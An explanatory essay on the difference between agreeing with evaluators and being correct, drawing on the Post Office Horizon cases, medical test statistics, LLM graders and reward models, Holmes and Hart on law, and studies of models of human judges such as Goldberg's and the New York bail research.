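# Predicting What Evaluators Would Decide and Deciding Correctly

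## How does predicting a verdict differ from reaching the right one?

Developers train many computer systems on decisions that people have made, such as court rulings, referees' scores or the choices of paid raters. They then test each system by counting how often its output matches further decisions of the same kind. A high count shows that the system predicts those people well. Whether it also decides well depends on how often the people were right and on which cases the system decides differently.

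A criminal trial in England shows that a person can correctly predict a verdict that is itself wrong. In October 2010 a jury at Guildford convicted Seema Misra, who ran a post office in West Byfleet, of stealing £74,609.84. The figure came from Horizon, the Post Office's computerised accounting system, and the prosecution seems to have had no independent evidence that the money was missing. She was sentenced to 15 months in prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in April 2021, in *Hamilton and Others v Post Office* (2021). Horizon had faults that could create shortfalls in a branch's accounts, nobody had checked the data from her branch for them, and there was no proof of an actual loss. The court ruled that she could not have had a fair trial and that the Post Office should not have prosecuted her. It did not have to find that no money was missing.

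According to the court's summary, *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), 42 people who had run branch post offices appealed against convictions from 2003 to 2013. The court quashed the convictions of 39 and upheld those of three, whose cases had not depended on Horizon. A program that had learnt from those years to answer "guilty" whenever Horizon showed a shortfall would probably have predicted the next few verdicts correctly. The Court of Appeal observed that each successful prosecution appeared to reinforce Horizon's claimed reliability, so people might even have taken the program's record as evidence that the data was sound.

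### Terms

The evaluator is whoever gives the verdicts that a system learns from or has to match: a judge, a rater, a reviewer, a grader. The verdict is what the evaluator actually decides about a case. The correct answer is what the verdict ought to be by the standard the evaluator should apply. For Misra's jury that standard was proof of theft, which the prosecution did not have. (Where an evaluator's word settles the matter, as a diner's does on which of two soups tastes nicer to that diner, verdict and correct answer coincide.)

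Agreement is the share of cases in which a system's output matches the evaluator's verdict. Accuracy is the share in which the output matches the correct answer. Evaluators' verdicts also have an accuracy, though it is often unknown.

Regulators of medical tests have long distinguished between these two numbers. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) allows manufacturers to report sensitivity and specificity (the shares of people with and without a condition whom the test classifies correctly) only if they compare the new test with the best available method of establishing whether someone has the condition. If they use a lesser method, they do the same calculations but must call the results "percent agreement", because "two tests could agree and both be wrong."

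Research papers often use "accuracy" for both predicting a verdict and reaching the right one. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI in dentistry, discusses models whose developers test them against an expert's marking of the same X-ray. That comparison is fair if the model's stated purpose is to find what an expert would see on the image, but describing agreement with the expert as detecting the disease is misleading.

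Evaluators' errors also come in two kinds. Noise is error that varies from one evaluator or occasion to another. A tired examiner marks an essay too low and a cheerful one marks it too high, but these errors cancel out over many markings. Systematic error is error that evaluators share in the same kind of case, so averaging does not remove it. Trust in Horizon's figures was a systematic error, so ten more juries with the same evidence would probably have convicted too. The FDA makes the same point about trials of medical tests, where adding subjects makes an estimate more precise but does not reduce its bias.

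### Where the distinction matters

Court forecasting programs learn from past cases with known outcomes. Some use the text of the case, some use the legally relevant facts, and others use circumstances such as which lower court heard it first. Some proponents want judges to consult the forecasts so that similar cases are decided alike. Bex and Prakken (2021) object in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*: "Correctly predicting a decision is not the same as predicting a correct decision." They contrast court decisions with skin cancer diagnosis, where a doctor and a program look at the same image and an examination of the cells shows which of them was right. A court forecasting program is scored on whether it matches the judge's decision, even when the judge misapplied the law.

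In peer review, other researchers score a paper, and an editor or conference committee accepts or rejects it. Developers train automated reviewers on those scores and decisions, or compare their output with them. But a journal wants a reviewer to judge whether a paper is sound and worth publishing, and many rejected papers may be both.

A language-model grader is a language model that developers ask to score an answer or pick the better of two. Often they haven't trained it specially for grading, and they use human verdicts only afterwards, to check its own. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted such graders to substitute for human preferences, which are slow and expensive to collect, so agreement with human verdicts was the right thing to measure. It is not the right measure when other researchers use the same kind of grader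 to decide whether an answer is correct.

Raters compare two replies to the same request and pick one, and a reward model learns to give the chosen reply the higher score. Developers then train another model to write replies that score highly. They want the score to measure quality, but the data only records which replies the raters picked. A scoring error has wider effects than a mistaken forecast, because training pushes the second model towards whatever scores highly.

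### What agreement reveals about accuracy

Suppose every verdict is yes or no, and one of the two is correct. Let *a* be the evaluator's accuracy and *g* the system's agreement with the evaluator. With only two possible verdicts, the system and the evaluator agree whenever both are right, and also whenever both are wrong. Let *w* be the share of cases in which both are wrong. Then both are right in *g* − *w* of cases. The evaluator is wrong in 1 − *a* of cases altogether, so the system alone is right in 1 − *a* − *w*. Adding up the cases in which the system is right:

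accuracy = (*g* − *w*) + (1 − *a* − *w*) = 1 + *g* − *a* − 2*w*

The agreement figure does not determine *w*, but *w* has limits. The shared mistakes cannot outnumber the evaluator's mistakes, so *w* is at most 1 − *a*. If *a* + *g* is at least 1, *w* can reach that value, which gives the system its lowest possible accuracy, *a* + *g* − 1. The value of *w* also cannot be negative. It cannot be less than *g* − *a* either, because a system that agrees with the evaluator more often than the evaluator is right must be agreeing with some mistakes. The smallest permitted *w* gives the highest possible accuracy, 1 − |*a* − *g*|.

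If an evaluator is right 80% of the time and a system agrees with the evaluator 85% of the time, the system's accuracy can be anywhere from 65% to 95%. In a hundred cases, the two disagree on 15. The system is right in 95 cases if it is right in all 15 disagreements, and in 65 cases if the evaluator is right in all 15.

| Out of 100 cases | All 15 disagreements where the evaluator was right | Disagreements spread evenly | All 15 disagreements where the evaluator was wrong |
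|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | 68 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 17 | 5 |
| Only the evaluator right | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Only the system right | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| System's accuracy | 65% | 71% | 95% |

If the system departs from the evaluator at random, we should expect the results in the middle column, where the system's accuracy is well below the evaluator's 80%. To do better than the evaluator, the system has to be right in more than half of their disagreements, which here means at least 8 of the 15.

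A system that is always right would agree with this evaluator in the 80 cases the evaluator gets right and disagree in the other 20, so its agreement on the same test would be 80%. Ranking systems by agreement would place it below the imitator, which agrees with the evaluator 85% of the time but could be right anywhere from 65% to 95% of the time. An imitator that matched every verdict would also repeat every mistake, so its accuracy would be 80%, the same as the evaluator's.

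Medical statisticians face the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect reference. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* notes that ignoring the reference's errors can make the new test look better or worse than it is. *Biomarker validation with an imperfect reference* (2018) uses the reference's known error rates to derive limits on the new test's true performance, and finds that these limits are tight enough to be useful in some cases and quite wide in others.

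Reviewing the disagreements can narrow the range. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer questions about medical images, used a language model to grade the answers and checked its grades against a simple program that compares text with the reference answer. On questions with a fixed set of answers, the two disagreed on 2,682 of 128,613 items. One of the study's authors, not a clinician, reviewed 150 of these and sided with the grader in 91.3%, because the text matcher mishandles synonyms and formatting. Counting every disagreement as the grader's mistake would have put its error rate at about 2.1%, and the review lowered that estimate to 0.18%. The lower estimate still assumes that the grader and the matcher were never wrong on the same item (*w* = 0).

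Researchers often treat agreement with human labels as a cautious estimate of accuracy, reasoning that the labels contain some errors and so the true figure must be higher. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) gives a condition under which this is justified. Where the labels are wrong, the system must give the correct answer more often than it gives any particular wrong one. For yes/no verdicts, the system must be right in more than half of the cases the evaluator gets wrong. In the example above, it would have to share fewer than 10 of the evaluator's 20 errors, and its accuracy would then exceed 85%.

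The condition held when Xu and colleagues tested it on two artificial tasks with known answers, such as naming the most common colour in a picture full of shapes. But their models for these tasks detected and counted the shapes, so they weren't especially likely to repeat a person's miscount. A system trained on people's verdicts is more likely to repeat their mistakes, which makes the condition most doubtful for the systems discussed here. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of correct answers to check whether it holds.

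### The human agreement level as a yardstick

Researchers who lack correct answers commonly rely on the human agreement level, which is how often two evaluators agree. Zheng and colleagues asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare chatbots' replies to 80 questions, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 make the same comparisons. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time.

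*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) still treats agreement with human experts as a sign of the quality of a model's labels. It reports that a language model labelling the steps of AI research agents agreed with the experts 95.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 92.6% of the time.

A machine can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that on every question, nine out of ten raters would pick the same reply. Two random raters would then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a system that always picks the majority's reply would agree with a random rater 90% of the time. The system does better because it has none of the individual rater's noise. These percentages would be the same if the majority were wrong every time, because the calculation doesn't depend on which reply is correct.

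How often evaluators agree can set an upper limit on their accuracy. Xu and colleagues show that if one evaluator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, two equally accurate evaluators who agree 81% of the time can each be right at most 90% of the time (the square root of 0.81). Agreement doesn't set a useful lower limit, because evaluators can agree on the same wrong answer.

When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's reasoning, and in 34% of cases the rater was willing to switch. This is some evidence about who was right in the disagreements, though a fluent explanation can also persuade people of a wrong answer.

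Even when the aim is only to measure agreement, the comparison with humans can make a machine grader look better than it is. Many studies pool several people's ratings into one label and score the grader against that, while scoring humans against other individual humans. Pooling reduces noise, so the grader is scored against a less noisy target than the humans are. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, re-examined three sets of ratings of software work, such as summaries of code, and compared each human with the pooled ratings of the rest. In this comparison, the best graders from the original studies scored below the humans overall. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its graders' agreement with labels pooled from five experts to the agreement between pairs of experts, and concludes from this uneven comparison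 that the graders are fit for use at scale.

Even a fair comparison with human ratings doesn't show whether the humans were measuring the right thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one grader's scores for 1,600 summaries of news articles with ratings from two separate panels, one of three experts and one of five crowdworkers recruited online. The grader's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers', on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. Both panels were consistent, so whether the grader looked fairly good or useless depended on which panel it was compared with. Narayanan adds that the data does not show either panel to be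 right.

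## Is there a right answer apart from what the evaluators say?

The arithmetic above is based on the assumption that every case has a correct answer separate from the evaluator's verdict. This conflicts with a famous theory of law. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, told law students that by "the law" he meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact" and nothing more.

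If he was right, a court whose rulings are final cannot be mistaken about the law. Its accuracy *a* is then 100%, the share of shared mistakes *w* is zero, and the formula for a system's accuracy reduces to *g*, the system's agreement with the court. A program that predicted every ruling correctly would therefore always be right about the law.

### Holmes's prediction theory

Holmes starts with why people pay lawyers. Judges direct the force of the state, and clients want to know when it will be used against them. A lawyer describing a contract dispute doesn't mention that the client wore a white hat when he made the contract, because the hat won't affect what the court does. For Holmes, statutes and textbooks only make such predictions easier to remember, and a legal duty is itself a prediction that a court will make you suffer if you do or fail to do certain things. The duty to keep a contract,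 for example, means that you must pay damages if you break it.

To keep moral ideas out of the subject, Holmes recommends looking at the law as a "bad man" would. This man cares nothing for his neighbours' ethics, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. He wants to know what the Massachusetts courts are likely to do, not whether their rulings follow from sound principles.

The theory covers only what the law is, so juries can still be wrong about facts, such as whether any money was missing from Seema Misra's post office. It is harder to see how, under the theory, a court could be wrong about the law. If one court rules one way and a later court reverses it, a good forecaster could have predicted both rulings, and the theory gives no reason to call the first an error.

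### Hart's reply and the scorer

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objects that Holmes's predictive theory of law fits a spectator's view of the courts but not the judge's. He points out in the opening chapter, *Persistent Questions*, that a judge who punishes someone takes the rule as a guide and its breach as the reason for punishing. She doesn't read the rule as a statement that she will probably punish. When she asks what the law requires, she cannot be asking what she is about to decide, and a forecast of her own ruling would give her no reason to make it.

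A later chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, adds that courts exist only because some rule gives certain people the authority to decide cases. If a community understood decisions and predictions but had no notion of a rule, its members could not tell a court's ruling from a private person's opinion.

In his best-known argument in that chapter, Hart imagines a game whose players at first keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and mostly agree. Then they appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. In one sense the score is now whatever the scorer says it is, because a player's own count no longer affects the result. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer's job is to apply it. If a drunk scorer records a run in cricket when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though the ruling is wrong.

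A player who says there was no run is unofficially applying the same rule as the scorer. Hart says it would be absurd to treat the player's statement as a failed prediction of the scorer's ruling.

Hart then imagines a different game, "scorer's discretion", with no scoring rule except the scorer's choice. The players could only predict the scorer's rulings, and it would make no sense to ask whether the scorer was right. Holmes's theory treats every court as if it were playing this game. Hart allows that a legal system could turn into such a game if judges disregarded the rules often enough and everyone accepted the results. An occasional bad ruling doesn't have that effect, just as one bad call doesn't stop a match from being cricket.

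### What a defender of Holmes can say

A defender can point out that Holmes was talking to people who would earn their living by appearing before judges or by keeping clients away from them, and that he asked them to ignore "other and greater things" for that purpose. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, observes that Holmes makes an abstract point about law by having his audience picture a lawyer advising a client. The theory works well for an adviser, because a client deciding whether to settle needs to know what the court will do, even if the court decides wrongly. Hart concedes that prediction may describe what advisers say about the law, and that a guarded forecast is often the most useful thing they can offer when the rules are unclear.

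The defender can also extend the theory to most judges. A trial judge whose rulings can be appealed might treat the law as a forecast of what the appeal court will hold. This doesn't work for the highest court, because there is no court above it whose decisions it could forecast.

At that level, though, the defender has another argument, which Hart himself sets out. Once a supreme court has ruled, calling the ruling wrong changes nobody's rights or duties, so it may seem meaningless to say so. Yet courts call their own past rulings wrong. When the US Supreme Court overruled Roe v Wade in 2022, the majority held that the 1973 decision, which had recognised a constitutional right to abortion, was wrong from the start. Someone who relied on Roe to forecast rulings would have done well for decades, but the justices disagreed about whether Roe had read the Constitution correctly, and a good forecasting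 record could not have settled that.

Holmes didn't stick to his theory either. In the same lecture he complains that judges neglect their duty to weigh social advantage, and that the highest courts have "floundered" because they lacked clear ideas. Rodes (1997), in *Non-Representational Jurisprudence*, calls this inconsistent, since Holmes seems to fault courts for getting the law wrong after defining it as a prediction of what they will do. A defender might answer that Holmes was criticising the law the courts had made, not their reading of it. That seems fair for the complaint about social advantage. But this defender still accepts that people can judge verdicts by something other than verdicts, which is all that the distinction between agreement and accuracy requires.

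Even the bad man has to take some interest in the standards that judges apply. Luban argues that he cannot avoid paying for negligence unless he knows which conduct counts as negligent, and that this remains partly a moral question. If he treats damages as a price for doing what he likes, he will forecast badly too. Courts have imposed punitive damages on companies that calculated it would be cheaper to pay than to obey, sometimes setting the award to remove exactly the money they hoped to save. Hart makes a similar point about chess: we can predict that a player will move the bishop diagonally because players accept the rule. (A forecasting program may get by on less, such as which lower court heard the case. It can exploit a regularity without any information about why judges produce it.)

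### Would perfect prediction make evaluation unnecessary?

An essay published in 2010 concludes that we would still need criteria for good judging even if a theory could predict how any given judge would decide any kind of case, because explaining what causes decisions and assessing their quality are different projects. The essay was written for a Duke Law School workshop on how to study and rate judges' performance, which the Bolch Judicial Institute's *Evaluating Judging, Judges, and Judicial Institutions* announced in 2009.

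Suppose the theory correctly predicts that one judge will jail a shoplifter and that another will only fine a shoplifter whose case is identical. If the law requires the same sentence in both cases, at least one judge has made a mistake. The theory predicted both decisions correctly, so we can't use its success to determine which judge was wrong.

*Evaluating Judicial Performance* (2017), the introduction to a collection of workshop papers, reports that there is no agreed basis for assessing the quality of judging, whether in general, in a specific court or by an individual judge. This makes it tempting to measure agreement with judges instead, since anyone can count it.

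Hart's scorer also differs from a judge in that a scorer's ruling affects one match, while a court's ruling in common-law countries such as England, the US and India can bind later courts. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* that judges in these countries shape the law as well as apply it, and must sometimes reinterpret old precedents to meet new social needs. A model trained on past cases is likely to repeat past interpretations, so matching past rulings is a poor test of whether it could do this part of the job. There is no obvious better test, because litigants, politicians, academics and the public disagree about which legal developments are good.

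Valvoda and colleagues think the test is much easier for lawyers. A lawyer's argument succeeds if it persuades judges, so a system that helps lawyers can reasonably aim to predict the verdict. Holmes's theory suits this work for the same reason it suits legal advice.

### Four kinds of standard

How a verdict can be wrong depends on the standard it has to meet. Sometimes the standard is a fact someone can check or a later outcome. Whether a patient has cancer, for example, doesn't depend on how many doctors think so. The doctors may all make the same mistake, and examining the cells can reveal it.

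Other verdicts apply a rule that needs interpretation. Hart's example is a ban on vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, so an official who admits one has made a mistake. But suppose a child arrives with an electric toy car. The people who wrote the rule never considered whether children's pleasure should outweigh the peace of the park, so somebody has to choose. Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* analyses a 1956 essay in which Hart describes discretion as reasoned and constrained, somewhere between arbitrary choice and mechanically applying a rule. Two careful officials might still reach different answers without either being wrong.

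This complicates the earlier calculations, which assumed that exactly one verdict was correct. If a system and a judge differ in 15 cases out of 100, and all 15 resemble the toy car, perhaps neither has made a mistake. But once a court's choice becomes a binding precedent, a system that decides the next such case differently makes a mistake.

Expert opinion is the standard for questions such as whether a mathematical result is important or an essay is well argued. One expert can be wrong by missing something the others would recognise once they saw it. The whole field can also be wrong, if its members would change their minds after hearing a better argument. A poll of experts is therefore good evidence, but it doesn't settle the question. Edlin makes a related proposal about courts in *Common Law Judging*. Drawing on Kant's theory of aesthetic judgement, he would assess a judge's individual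 perspective by its validity between people instead of its objective truth.

With personal preference, the evaluator seems to have the last word, as the diner does about the two soups.

Most of the verdicts that developers use for training combine several of these standards:

| Verdict | Checkable fact or outcome | Rule that needs interpretation | Expert opinion | Personal preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
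| Legal ruling | Did the defendant take the money? | Does the statute cover what he did? | Did a surgeon meet the profession's standards? | The judge's own taste should not count |
| Paper acceptance | Do the calculations hold up? | Does the paper meet the journal's criteria? | Is the result important? | A reviewer's favourite topics should not count |
| Graded answer | Is the sum right? | Does the answer earn the mark under the scheme? | Is the essay well argued? | Counts only if the task is to please the grader |
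| Preference rating | Are the replies' statements true? | Did the reply follow the instructions? | Is the medical advice sound? | Which reply does the rater like? |

The balance varies within each row. Grading arithmetic is almost entirely a matter of fact, while grading poems is mostly a matter of expert opinion and partly of taste. Holmes would probably object to the last entry for legal rulings. He thought that on contested questions of policy a decision could only "embody the preference of a given body in a given time and place". If so, some rulings depend on preference, as judging the soup does, more than most judges would admit, though who took the money is still a question of fact.

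### Can a rater be wrong about her own preference?

A diner comparing soups is playing "scorer's discretion", a game in which the scorer's choice is the scoring rule. She can't misapply the rule, although she might press the wrong button when she records her choice. The same may not be true of a person who compares two chatbot replies, although the tasks look similar.

Suppose she has asked when her tax return is due. One reply is warm and clear but gives a date a month too late. The other is curt but gives the right date. She doesn't know the date, and she picks the warm reply. She does like it, but if she learns the real deadline, she will probably want the other one. She is then more likely to say that she chose badly than that her tastes have changed, because her choice depended on a false belief about the deadline.

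So liking an answer now is different from endorsing it once its errors are known. Sometimes knowing about the errors makes no difference. A parent who prefers the bedtime story with a talking fox will go on preferring it after someone points out that foxes don't talk. For the tax question the two come apart, and only the first is beyond correction. (They may also come apart when a rater sincerely enjoys being flattered.)

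It is difficult to find out what a rater would endorse. Zheng and colleagues' raters were sometimes willing to switch after reading GPT-4's reasoning, but in some of those cases they may have been abandoning the better reply. To apply the test properly, someone has to check the facts to identify the errors. Developers could also abuse the test by dismissing any preference they dislike as one that a better-informed person wouldn't hold. Limiting the test to errors that they can demonstrate to the rater reduces this danger.

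In other cases there may be no settled preference. Hart says that people who write a rule have no definite aim for cases they haven't imagined, and that they make their aim more definite when they decide such a case. A rater who has never thought about whether she prefers short or thorough replies may be in the same position. If she picks the short reply today and the thorough one tomorrow, neither choice has to be a mistake.

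Even a fully informed rater is the final authority only on her own preferences. Developers use her choices to decide how a model will answer other people, who may want something else or know less about the subject. Her choice can accurately reflect what she likes and still be wrong about what would help them.

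## When does a model of a judge do better than the judge?

By 1970, psychologists had several examples of simple formulas that imitated a person's judgments and gave better answers than the person did. The formulas were fitted only to the person's judgments, with no data on which of them were mistakes.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, explains how a model of a judge can do better than the judge, using the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. She considers facts such as the caller's past attempts and access to a weapon, and from experience she has a fair idea of how much each one matters. But she gets tired, bored and distracted, so she might rate the same caller differently on another day. If a researcher takes a few hundred of her ratings and fits a formula that predicts them from the recorded facts,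 the formula can reflect the weight she usually gives to past attempts but not her tiredness, which is unrelated to the facts about the caller. For a new caller, it gives roughly the rating she would give on an average day.

Goldberg supposes that the judge's ratings correlate about 0.40 with what callers later do, and asks whether anyone could raise this to 0.50 without finding out what any caller did. This is possible in a simple case, where the ratings are a weighted sum of the facts plus pure noise. If the ratings correlate 0.8 with that sum, the sum alone correlates 0.40 ÷ 0.8 = 0.50 with the outcomes.

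### Goldberg's 29 psychologists

Goldberg tested the idea on data that another psychologist, Paul Meehl, had collected from seven US hospitals and clinics. The 861 patients had each been diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis and had filled in the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that yields 11 scores. Meehl gave the scores to 29 clinical psychologists, who rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. He chose this task because clinicians believed telling psychosis from neurosis depended on the pattern of the scores, which should have put a formula that only adds them up at a disadvantage.

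For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated, and the other four were only slightly less accurate. The models were also usually more accurate on patients they hadn't been fitted to. When Goldberg fitted them to half the patients and tested them on the other half, they were more accurate than the psychologists in 86% of the comparisons. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the patients, they were still more accurate in 72%.

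(The diagnoses were themselves clinicians' verdicts. Those clinicians had more information than the questionnaire provides, so their verdicts are a reasonable standard for the ratings, though some of them were probably wrong.)

### What the model gains and loses

A weighted sum can also discard something useful. For example, a high score on one scale may matter only when another score is low, and an experienced psychologist may notice this. A formula that adds up the scores can't represent that skill, so it loses it along with the noise. Goldberg's formula compares this loss with the gain from removing the noise.

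The formula starts from an equation that splits a judge's performance into two parts. (In this research a "judge" is anyone who makes such assessments.) The first part comes from whatever a weighted sum of the inputs can reproduce, and the second from everything else:

judge's correlation with the correct answers = *G* · *Re* · *Rs* + *C* · √(1 − *Re*²) · √(1 − *Rs*²)

The model reproduces the weighted sum perfectly every time, so for the model *Rs* is 1 and the second part disappears:

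model's correlation with the correct answers = *G* · *Re*

Subtracting the first from the second gives the model's advantage:

advantage = *G* · *Re* · (1 − *Rs*) − *C* · √(1 − *Re*²) · √(1 − *Rs*²)

| Term | Meaning | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Re* | Correlation between the correct answers and the weighted sum that fits them best | 0.46 | 0.46 |
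| *Rs* | Correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum that fits them best | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| *G* | Correlation between those two weighted sums | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| *C* | Correlation between what the first sum misses in the correct answers and what the second misses in the ratings | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Judge's result | Correlation between ratings and diagnoses | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Model's result | Correlation between the model's ratings and diagnoses | 0.31 | 0.33 |

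For the typical psychologist, the gain is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or about 0.072. The loss is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.045. The difference, about 0.03, matches the rise from 0.28 to 0.31.

If a judge departs from the weighted sum purely at random, *C* is zero and nothing is lost by ignoring the departures, so the model does better as long as the judge's policy has some merit. If the departures tend to be right, *C* is positive and the model may do worse. This happened with 181 of the patients, all at one clinic, where the typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.20 with the diagnoses and the typical model's only 0.13. The psychologists' weights were a poor match for the best ones (*G* was 0.24), but their departures from those weights were unusually good (*C* was 0.19). If a judge follows a weighted sum exactly, *Rs* is 1 and the model repeats the judge's ratings.

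The last column of the table is for an imaginary judge whose rating of each patient is the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings. This average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, well above the typical psychologist's 0.28. A model of the average reached only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the model had little left to remove, and it lost whatever the psychologists had in common in how they read patterns of scores.

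Where many people have judged every case, a model of their average judgment is unlikely to be more accurate than the average itself. The model can still save money, because the psychologists have to rate patients only once to build it, whereas producing an average requires them to read every new patient's scores. Goldberg considered looking for a single psychologist whose model would beat the average, but found no reliable way to pick one without the diagnoses. The psychologists whose ratings were easiest to predict were no more accurate than the rest.

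Neither averaging nor modelling removes the errors that judges share. Goldberg had used actual diagnoses to develop a formula that adds three of the scores and subtracts two. It reached 0.44, while the best of the 29 psychologists reached 0.39.

### How much of the judge's policy does the model need?

The obvious explanation for these results is that the judge has good principles but applies them unreliably. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, points out that this needs a further test, because any formula is perfectly consistent, including one that isn't modeled on the judge. To show that the judge's weights contribute to the model's advantage, the model has to beat formulas whose weights don't come from the judge.

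Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, had made this comparison with data from five studies, including Goldberg's. They put all the inputs on the same scale and made sure that each counted in the right direction, so that higher test scores, for example, raised an applicant's predicted grades. Then they chose the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each study. On average, the random formulas did about as well as the models of the judges. On Goldberg's data they reached 0.30, against 0.31 for the models. In a study of graduate students at the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the students' later ratings by faculty, a model of the committee reached 0.25, and random weights averaged 0.39. Giving every input the same weight did better still, at 0.48, and equal weights beat the models of the judges in all five studies. (The committee's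 own figure rests on only 23 students.)

The sizes of the weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same inputs usually give similar rankings. Even if two inputs are unrelated, a sum that counts the first double has a correlation of 0.80 with one that counts the second double. So the model mostly takes from the judge a list of things to look at and whether each one counts for or against. Dawes thinks experts excel at identifying both but are much worse at combining the information.

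One of his examples is a study of doctors who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. The doctors scored several features of each biopsy and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula fitted to the survival times could predict survival from the doctors' scores for the individual features. A model of the overall ratings would not have helped, because the ratings contained no useful policy to extract.

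Dawes knew of one published exception to the models' success. A researcher named Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, based on five financial ratios. The officers were right about 74% of the time and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own model. Goldberg then reanalysed the data. Some of the ratios had a few extreme values, which can distort a weighted sum, and after he rescaled them 72% of the models beat their officers. The result of such a contest can therefore depend on how the researcher prepares the inputs. (The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, was right 80% of the time.)

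### How large is the gain across studies?

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies with 52 tasks and 1,110 models of individual judges. "Bootstrapping" here means replacing a judge with a model of that judge. The tasks ranged from diagnosing heart disease to predicting share prices. On average, the models' correlation with the correct answers was 0.07 higher than the judges' (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). The models did better than the judges on 42 of the 52 tasks.

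The gain varied widely. Students who estimated runners' marathon times from written profiles did worse than their models by 0.16 to 0.24. Four people who forecast temperature and rainfall did exactly as well as their models. Clinicians who guessed people's IQ from a summary of their responses to inkblots did better than their models by 0.14 or more, but those models may have been bad because they had ten inputs and were fit to only 30 cases.

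Averaged over all tasks, the gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. Goldberg's formula would predict this difference if experts are more consistent, or if more of their departures from a simple rule are justified. But the two confidence intervals overlap, and Kaufmann and Wittmann don't consider the difference clearly established. The gain was also larger when the standard was an objective fact (0.08) than when it was someone's opinion (0.03), but only four tasks used an opinion as the standard.

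When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error and other flaws in the data, the average gain rose to 0.23. They could do this for only 31 of the studies, so the two averages are not directly comparable. The corrected figure is an estimate of what the studies would have found with better measurements, so the uncorrected 0.07 is the better guide to what someone would gain from using such a model. They left out studies in which the judges received feedback on their accuracy, and people who get regular feedback might be harder to outperform.

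### Bail decisions in New York

Most of these experiments asked people to rate written profiles, with nothing at stake. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, working paper 2017, journal article 2018) tested models of judges on real court decisions. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law told judges to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court, which gives researchers a checkable outcome to compare the decisions with.

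The data covered 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City from 2008 to 2013. The researchers set aside about a quarter of them for a final test. They first trained a model to use a defendant's current charge, criminal record and age to predict whether the defendant would miss a court date. The model combined many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before, so it could use combinations of facts that a weighted sum would miss. The judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model ranked as riskiest. Of those released, 56% failed to appear, compared with 15% of released defendants overall.

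This doesn't yet prove that the judges made mistakes. They might have recognised the risk and released these people anyway, because they were very reluctant to jail anyone. Decisions to jail can't be checked either, since a defendant in jail has no chance to miss a court date. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes the general difficulty that when people's decisions determine which outcomes become visible, the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample.

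Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Within a courthouse, which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers divided the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 83% of defendants, and the outcome was known for all of those released. The next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If judges jail the riskiest defendants first, the extra defendants this second group jailed should be the riskiest of those the most lenient group would have released.

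The researchers then took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and simulated jailing more of them, starting with those the model gave the highest predicted risk, until the jailing rate matched the second group's. This procedure only removes people from the released group, so it requires no guess about what a jailed person would have done if released. The second group of judges had 9.9% fewer failures to appear than the most lenient group. Jailing the same number of extra people in the model's order would have produced 20.1% fewer than the most lenient group.

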